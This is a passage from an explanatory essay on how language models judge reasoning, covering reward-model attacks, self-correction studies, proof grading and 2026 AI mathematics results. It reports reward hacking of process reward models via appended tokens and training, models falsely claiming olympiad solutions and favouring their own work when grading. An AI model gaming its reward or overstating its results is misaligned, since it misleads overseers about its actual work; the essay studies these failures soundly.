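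In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens with three open process reward models for mathematics. They searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. Appending 100 such tokens raised the average score given by the smallest judge (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.24 to 0.95. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", and they also worked on problems from another year's competition. The attack had much less effect on the 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, whose score rose from 0.29 to 0.35. The third judge, from the Qwen family, gave lower scores after the attack than before.

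The researchers then trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on competition problems, with a judge's scores as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while the model solved fewer than 4% of the problems. A model this small would solve few of them anyway, but it is worrying that its scores became nearly perfect with almost no improvement in accuracy.

The model learned to exploit each judge differently. One judge rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning. The Qwen judge, which had resisted the token attack, rewarded answers that avoided mistakes by saying very little. This fits how the researchers combined that judge's scores. Each solution got the score of its worst step, so an extra step could lower the score but never raise it.

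Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these judges detect fluent writing more than correct reasoning, which goes somewhat further than their results support. When they paired a solution with an unrelated question, one judge's score typically fell by about 0.8, so its score depended on more than style. But the Qwen judge's score for the mismatched solution mostly stayed high.

The results also complicate Byrnes's argument for keeping the rating of thoughts separate from generating them. The language model in this experiment couldn't alter its judge, yet it still learned to get high ratings for bad work. Byrnes's assessors keep learning from what happens, which would correct some of these errors, but a judge that engineers train once and then leave fixed gets no such correction. Engineers with an answer key can keep checking whether high scores still go to right answers, but without one they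 may not notice when wrong answers start to score well.

### Judging work before it is finished

In a long task, a judge is most useful before the end, when there is still time to change course. A value function can judge this early because it estimates the chance of success from a given step. A process reward model trained on sampled continuations is close to a value function, because its labels measure that chance. The main verifier built by Cobbe and colleagues was also a value function, predicting after every token whether the solution would turn out right. After a slower start, it did better than a version that judged only the finished solution.

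AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, is the clearest case in which judgement came as readily as production. It had a single neural network with two outputs. One gave each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$, and the other gave an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program played against itself, and training adjusted both outputs together to reduce

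$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the actual result of the game, and $\pi_a$ is how strongly the program preferred move $a$ after searching ahead. The first term improves the judging of positions and the second improves the choice of moves.

This matters for Harth's type B reasoning because AlphaZero learned to judge moves like his quiet bishop retreat. No single judgement had to be checkable, because the rules determined the result of every game and the program could play millions of them. Many research decisions have neither advantage, since an idea may take years to succeed or fail, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

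Value functions have had a more mixed record in language models. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers used, trains a separate value network alongside the language model. In 2024, the researchers behind a method called VinePPO compared such a network's estimates with how often the model actually succeeded when it continued from the same point, and found the estimates poor. GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced the same year, dropped the value network altogether. It has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

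$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, every token in the successful ones gets a value of about +1.7, and every token in the others gets about −0.6. A good step in a failed attempt therefore gets the same negative value as the mistake that made it fail.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, and its January 2025 report on that model lists process reward models among the attempts that didn't work. DeepSeek's reasons were that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to tell whether a given step is right, and that the model being trained learns to exploit the judge.

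Researchers are still developing ways to judge partial work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes PRIME, a method that derives rewards for individual steps from the results of whole attempts. RL Tango similarly trains its step verifier without step labels. Both methods reduce the work needed to judge steps, but they still need some way to tell which attempts succeeded.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about value functions. Sutskever said that they didn't play a very prominent role at the time but that he fully expected people to use them. In his example, a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and then concludes that it is unpromising. With a value function, the model can learn right away that it shouldn't have taken that approach. Citing the DeepSeek-R1 paper, Patel suggested that the range of possible partial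 attempts might be too wide for a model to learn to estimate their value. Sutskever replied that this might be difficult but that deep learning could do it.

Sutskever also described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles and speak well, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought this might mean that evolution hardwired emotions to shape the human value function in an important way, which resembles the role Byrnes gives the steering subsystem. He wasn't sure whether a model could get something equivalent from learning to predict text.

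But Sutskever thought that a model could learn anything without a value function, only more slowly, and that a more fundamental problem is how much worse models generalise than people. On long tasks, though, learning without a good value function can be very slow. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, and if a model completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight will contain a success.

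## Whether training a model to answer also teaches it to check itself

Engineers could do without a separate judge if a model learned to check its own work while it learned to answer. The first careful tests were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its answer without outside help such as an answer key or a second model. Each model solved a problem, wrote a review of its solution, and answered again after reading the review.

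| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | School mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On math problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

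Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but their programs used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model didn't have to judge whether its answer was right, and it never revised a right answer, so even random revisions could not have lowered its score.

The method still failed when the researchers changed the request. When they simply asked Llama-2 to verify its answer, its accuracy fell less in mathematics, but on the common-sense questions it fell from 64.0% to 24.0% after one review and recovered only to 43.0% after a second. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another over two rounds, which produced nine responses and an accuracy of 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

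### Where the rechecking came from

These models date from before companies began training models to reason at length. In January 2025, DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* described a model that rechecked its work without being asked. The report covers both R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, which is the cleaner test. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, but not for checking its work. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

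During this training, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "wait" three times, described an "aha moment" and began to re-evaluate its steps. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their count rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

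The word counts are weaker evidence than they look. R1-Zero's responses also became much longer, and the list includes ordinary words like "but", so some of the increase may come from the longer text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, around the time "wait" became common.

Reinforcement learning also did not create the habit from nothing, since researchers cited in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) saw models reflect on their answers before this training began. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, found the ability even earlier, while models were still learning to predict text. Its researchers tested 40 snapshots that developers had saved during that stage from OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They showed each snapshot a question and a worked solution in which another model had planted an error. When they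 added the word "Wait," and let the snapshot continue, one early snapshot wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow!"

The six sets of questions gave 240 combinations of snapshot and question set. The snapshots corrected at least one planted error in 231 of these combinations, but corrected at least one of their own wrong solutions in only 154.

A single success is an easy standard to meet, so the trends matter more. On planted errors, accuracy rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of training computation, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84. On the snapshots' own errors in school mathematics, the correlation for accuracy was only 0.26, although the correlation for how often they pointed out an error was 0.75. Further training therefore led the models to report errors in their own work more often, but had much less effect on whether they fixed them. These problems were unusually hard, however,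 because the researchers kept only questions that every snapshot of the same size had got wrong.

Another experiment separated noticing a planted error from repairing it. The researchers compared the results with "Wait," to results with no added text and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy after "Wait," approximately followed

$$A_{\text{wait}}=e\,A_{\text{told}}+(1-e)\,A_{\text{none}}$$

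Here $e$ is how often the model pointed out an error after "Wait,". $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the text already included an admission of a mistake, and $A_{\text{none}}$ is the share of problems it solved with no added text and without mentioning an error. If $A_{\text{told}}$ is 60%, $A_{\text{none}}$ is 20%, and the model notices half of the errors, it would solve 40% of problems. Once a model had noticed the error, it did about as well as when the text had already pointed to a mistake.

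But every solution in these tests was wrong, so a model that always objected would score well. The models that Huang and colleagues tested failed largely by objecting to correct answers, which tests of this kind can't detect.

### How often rechecking changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a reasoning model keeps thinking after it has reached an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1. A language model marked every point where a response reached a candidate answer, and a program checked each candidate against the answer key.

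More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate answer left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This later reasoning used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking should help more.

The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because a model that already has the right answer has nothing to correct. A fairer measure is the share of errors that rechecking removes. When the researchers stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its further reasoning had removed about a fifth of its errors, though some of the drop may have come from stopping it too early by mistake. This is still an improvement on 2023, when reviewing an answer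 usually made it worse.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with an answer key, and found that training improved the models' first answers much more than their ability to correct them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the gain from later rechecking grew by only 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

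Showing models examples of successful corrections didn't help either. The researchers built five training sets that differed in how many of the problems, from none to all, came with a solution that reached a wrong answer and then fixed it. Models trained on each set replaced a wrong candidate with a right one about 4% to 6% of the time.

These results leave out any checking before the first candidate answer. If a model corrects an error in its third line, the method counts the correction as part of a better first try. Some of the 7.7-point gain could therefore come from better judgement.

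### Written checks that have no effect

A correct check can also have no influence on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in a chain of thought and asking the model for its final answer. In one example, they altered the early steps but left a correct check in place. Despite the check, the model gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers.

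They gave each step a score based on how much it affected the model's original answer:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the probability of that answer when the researchers alter the numbers in the step. They measure it once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The second measurement is important for checks because a check that confirms a correct calculation may add nothing when the earlier steps are right, but it should help the model recover when their numbers are wrong.

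On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so they moved the probability by at most one percentage point in either condition. The share was nearly 30% for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks. Chen and colleagues cite this work and an earlier study to claim that most of what looks like checking is fake, but the scores show only that some of it is.

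Zhao and colleagues then looked for a way to make the models use their checks. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished influential steps from the rest, and added it while the model processed a check it would otherwise ignore. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of the cases where a model had written a correct check but followed the earlier mistake anyway. Bertolazzi and colleagues had similarly found that, on simple sums, a model contained the information it needed to catch an error but didn't use it.

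### Training to answer or to judge

If ordinary training gives a model only a limited ability to correct itself, engineers can reward it directly for judging. Chen and colleagues compared this kind of training with answer training on their three Qwen2.5 models, using the same mathematics problems and 1,000 steps for each.

In judge training, the model first wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program used the answer key to label each solution right or wrong. The researchers discarded problems that the model never solved and selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest. The model earned a reward only when it judged a solution correctly.

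They tested the models' judgement on solutions to benchmark problems by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Parameters | Correct verdicts before training | After answer training | After judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

They also compared how well the trained models solved problems themselves, on six mathematics benchmarks:

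| Parameters | Solved after answer training | Solved after judge training | Tokens per solution after answer training | Tokens per solution after judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, models that received no reward for solving problems solved about as many as models trained to solve them, and the largest needed only about a quarter of the tokens. At 7 billion parameters, though, the models trained as judges scored higher on one standard benchmark (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%).

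Chen and colleagues suggest that the solutions became shorter because the models learned to recognise when a solution was likely to be wrong, and so stopped making redundant checks. There is a simpler explanation for why judging helps a model solve problems. Zhou and colleagues found that models often judge a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also reward correct solving, so training a model to judge would partly train it to answer.

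The comparison of problem-solving also lacks the models' scores before training, so equal scores afterwards could mean that both methods helped a lot or that neither helped much. In another experiment, which took the most common of 32 answers as the final one, the smallest model solved 52.2% of one benchmark before training, 54.2% after answer training and 55.2% after judge training. Neither method raised this score much, although the accuracy of single answers may have risen more.

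### How far the asymmetry goes

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to judge improves its answers, but training it to answer doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in its judgement. The smallest model is a poor test of whether answer training improves judgement, because if that training barely improved its answers, there is little reason to expect its judgement to improve.

The largest model's results fit the claim poorly. Answer training raised its accuracy at judging by 4.4 points, nearly nine-tenths of the 5.0-point gain from judge training. The asymmetry might fade as models grow, or the 7-billion-parameter model might be an exception. Results from three models aren't enough to tell which, particularly since the middle one got worse at judging after answer training.

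Because these verdicts concern another model's solutions, they may also overstate how well a model can catch its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own, depending on the model. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own comparable errors.

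The larger model's 4.4-point gain might do little to improve its self-checking, as with the reasoning-trained Qwen models that Lu and colleagues examined.

Chen and colleagues tested self-judgement directly in the smallest model. Its accuracy at judging its own solutions didn't improve during answer training. They also had the model choose among its answers using both which answer was most common and its own verdicts. After answer training, the verdicts lowered accuracy on two of four benchmarks and made almost no difference on the others. After judge training, they raised accuracy on three and left the fourth unchanged. The gains were small, and the largest, from 3.3% to 6.7% on AIME 2025, came from solving one more problem out of 30.

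Another experiment tested checking in the middle of a solution, which *First Try Matters* had left out. The researchers took the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the beginnings to include mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. Judge training made models much better at recovering from these mistakes, while answer training helped only marginally. This is the best support for the asymmetry, because the models had to notice the mistakes without being asked for a verdict. But the mistakes came from another model, and OLMo-2's snapshots were much better at correcting planted errors than their own.

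Developers can combine the two kinds of training. At every model size, Chen and colleagues got the highest average accuracy from answer training when they regularly interrupted it with a phase of judge training. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.3% of problems this way, compared with 38.9% after answer training alone and 37.2% when both abilities were rewarded within the same step. For the 3-billion-parameter model, though, alternating was no better than judge training alone (29.4% against 29.5%).

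Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison on larger models. The closest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who found that answer training hardly improved later corrections in a 32-billion-parameter model. That is consistent with the asymmetry, but it doesn't show how such a model would respond to a reward for judging.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a related method in which one model both solves problems and judges its answers, and keeps learning while it works on test problems. Removing the internal verifier cut the share of AIME 2025 problems the model solved on a single attempt from 13.5% to 8.5%. The reward for judging needed careful design. When it treated accepting a wrong answer the same as rejecting a right one, the verifier kept accepting too many wrong answers, and the model then learned from those errors.

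## Judging mathematical proofs

A solution graded only on its final answer can get full credit despite bad reasoning. To measure how much this matters, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read models' solutions to competition problems in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two models found the right answers about equally often.

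Proofs are a good test of a model's judgement because an expert can grade a proof and compare the model's verdict with that grade. No automatic test exists for a proof written in ordinary language, so judging one is closer to Harth's type B reasoning than checking the card puzzle is. But experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, two judges grading the same proof reached the same verdict 90.4% of the time.

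If someone translates a proof into a formal language, a program can check it. In Lean, one such language, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so gaps are easy to find. But the kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. For example, if someone translating the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number.

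### Models as graders in early 2025

The first careful tests suggested that models couldn't judge proofs at all. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and experts graded each attempt out of 7. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less.

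Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3. Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to grade all the solutions, giving them the grading scheme and a verified solution.

| Author of the proofs | Experts' score | Score from o3-mini | Score from Claude 3.7 | Score from o4-mini |
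|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also got the order wrong, putting QwQ above all ten other models. o4-mini came much closer to the experts, but it favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41.3%.

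### Good verdicts on other models' proofs

Within months, newer models were judging proofs about as well as people, at least when the only task was to mark a proof correct or incorrect. *The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, with verdicts from 13 experts. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 89.3% of the time. Taking the majority of five judgments per proof raised this to 90.8%.

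This is close to the 90.4% agreement between two experts. Each expert was probably right about 95% of the time, since two people who independently make errors on 5% of cases agree on about 90%. But 64% of the test proofs were wrong, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning, scored 61.4%.

Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the contrast with *Proof or Bluff?* to their newer models, clearer instructions and easier task, since a yes-or-no verdict is simpler than a score. Access to the official solution made little difference; GPT-5's accuracy with it was 89.0%.

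Three of the four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs, while Qwen3 was most accurate on its own. o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with about 85% to 88% of those by the other three models. Self-judgement still helped o4-mini choose between attempts. On 60 hard problems, its proofs were correct 26% of the time. This rose to about 36% when it picked one of eight proofs using its own verdicts or scores, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs.

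The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the experts' verdicts, which raised its accuracy as a judge from 70.7% to 83.8%, as high as o4-mini's. It helped that the test proofs were of the same kind as the training proofs, but some of the improvement carried over to other kinds. So direct training works well for judging proofs, once experts have supplied the labels.

### Gold medals and a harder grading test

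In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and two of its developers discussed this blank answer in a Scientific American interview as a step towards models that don't make things up. One blank answer is weak evidence of that, but the models in *Proof or Bluff?* would probably have submitted a false proof.

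Google DeepMind's researchers also published a test of grading. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, collected 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems with grades from human experts. A model sees a problem and a solution, without a reference proof or grading scheme, and has to label the solution correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four labels are about equally common, so guessing gets about 25% right. The same paper measured how well the models wrote proofs for problems from the same advanced set:

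| Model | Points for writing proofs | Correct labels when grading | Average error in points when grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

The gold-medal model earned more than three times as many points as o3 for writing proofs, but it was hardly a better grader: it chose the right label less often than o3, though its mistakes were slightly smaller. Training had made the model much better at producing proofs without improving its judgement as much. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in far smaller models.

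The test itself may explain part of this result. The solutions came from internal models that Google built during its olympiad project, so the gold-medal model may have been judging work much like its own. The boundary between "partly correct" and "incorrect" is also set by convention. When Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro reference solutions and grading guidelines, its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. But averaging over 30 problems hides many individual mistakes, and the researchers still relied on human grades for their main results.

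### Training a model to find faults in its own proofs

DeepSeek made judgement a training goal for its next mathematics model from the start. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

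They trained a verifier to read a proof, describe any faults and give a score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier earned

$$1-|s'-s|$$

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it describes don't exist. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's written criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it.

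The generator started as a copy of the verifier and was trained to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. But at first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

The remedy was to pay the generator for honest self-assessment. After each proof it writes a criticism of its own work and a score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$, the meta-verifier gives the criticism a grade $m$, and the reward is

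$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

provided that the response has the right format. With full marks for the criticism ($m=1$), this gives:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but it earns even more for a better proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before submitting it.

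As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier criticised and scored each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every criticism that reported a fault. If it confirmed enough of the criticisms with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

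If the verifier misses a certain kind of error every time, the method labels the flawed proof as correct and trains the next verifier on that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't quantify the agreement.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs the mathematicians accepted in full had passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

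This is strong evidence against the view that a language model needs a specialised part to judge its reasoning. One network both wrote and judged the proofs, and no answer key existed for them. But the training depended on experts who could grade the first proofs and who largely agreed about them. Every competition problem also has a fairly short solution that somebody already knows, while a research problem may not.

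### Aletheia and research problems

Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia uses a similar cycle. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the system writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia repeats the cycle until the result seems reliable and searches the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist.

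Aletheia worked through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved four open ones on its own. But *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 13 (6.5%) of the 200 candidate solutions that received a clear grade were "meaningfully correct".

Open problems are so hard that most attempts fail, so most of the proofs that even a decent verifier accepts are false. A share this low therefore doesn't mean that Aletheia judges worse than the olympiad models.

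A proof can be logically correct and still not answer the intended question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that an AI system solved with a Lean proof, although the wording on the Erdős Problems website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI systems on ten lemmas from their own current research for the First Proof project. Experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such solutions are correct without expert review. Experts also found the solutions hard to judge. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the project, told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*,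 that the systems make mistakes no human who understood the terms would make.

### Hundreds of manuscripts

Formal proofs can spare experts much of this work. In mid-2025, models were still much worse at writing them than at writing proofs in ordinary language. The best model that wrote proofs in Lean solved under 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of a sample of them in ordinary language. Quartz (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had published Lean proofs for its model Astra's results on ten open problems, and that none contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

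OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts the model had written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

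OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that figure includes only faults that people found quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

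Other readers couldn't get far enough to look for errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee tells of a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the major results a serious hallucination. That verdict may have been wrong, since a weaker model could reject a true proof simply because the claim looks implausible. Lee's account doesn't include enough detail to tell whether that happened here.

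A Lean proof hasn't always settled whether a written proof is correct, either. In September, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. If so, the theorem is probably true, but nobody has formally checked the published argument.

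OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Proving existence is part of another famous problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes. His complaint is that OpenAI claimed more than the formal theorem states, not that the kernel made a mistake.

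Without a formal proof, checking is slow. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that nobody had verified the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture by late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. According to *FT*, researchers have verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, but the summary doesn't identify them or explain how they checked it.

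### How much of the judging the models did

A model that can submit proofs to Lean can keep trying until one passes, even if it can't tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tested AI systems on 68 open problems and formally verified every solution, is therefore good evidence that a system can solve such problems but weak evidence about its judgement. The systems still had to choose which attempts to continue within a budget of $300 per problem, but a formal check of the finished proof can't measure how well they chose.

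People often do some of the checking too. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a version of Deep Think that checked its output with a long chain of verification calls, after which human experts added their own checks. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote a proof and Claude translated it into Lean under a mathematician's supervision. Lean's kernel then checked the formal proof, providing a guarantee that neither model could.

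OpenAI's largest results probably required more judgement from the model. The company said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 on formalising and verifying it. If the model worked without Lean for the first 88 hours, it had to recognise a promising argument and develop it with no outside check. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every October manuscript came from one prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. That agent would have had to decide for itself when a proof was finished. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

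OpenAI could answer much of this question with records it presumably has. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it considered significant enough, so the collection leaves out most of the roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI also disclosed how often the model declared a proof complete that Lean or an expert later found false, mathematicians could estimate the model's false acceptance rate on research problems.

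## Judging work that has no answer key

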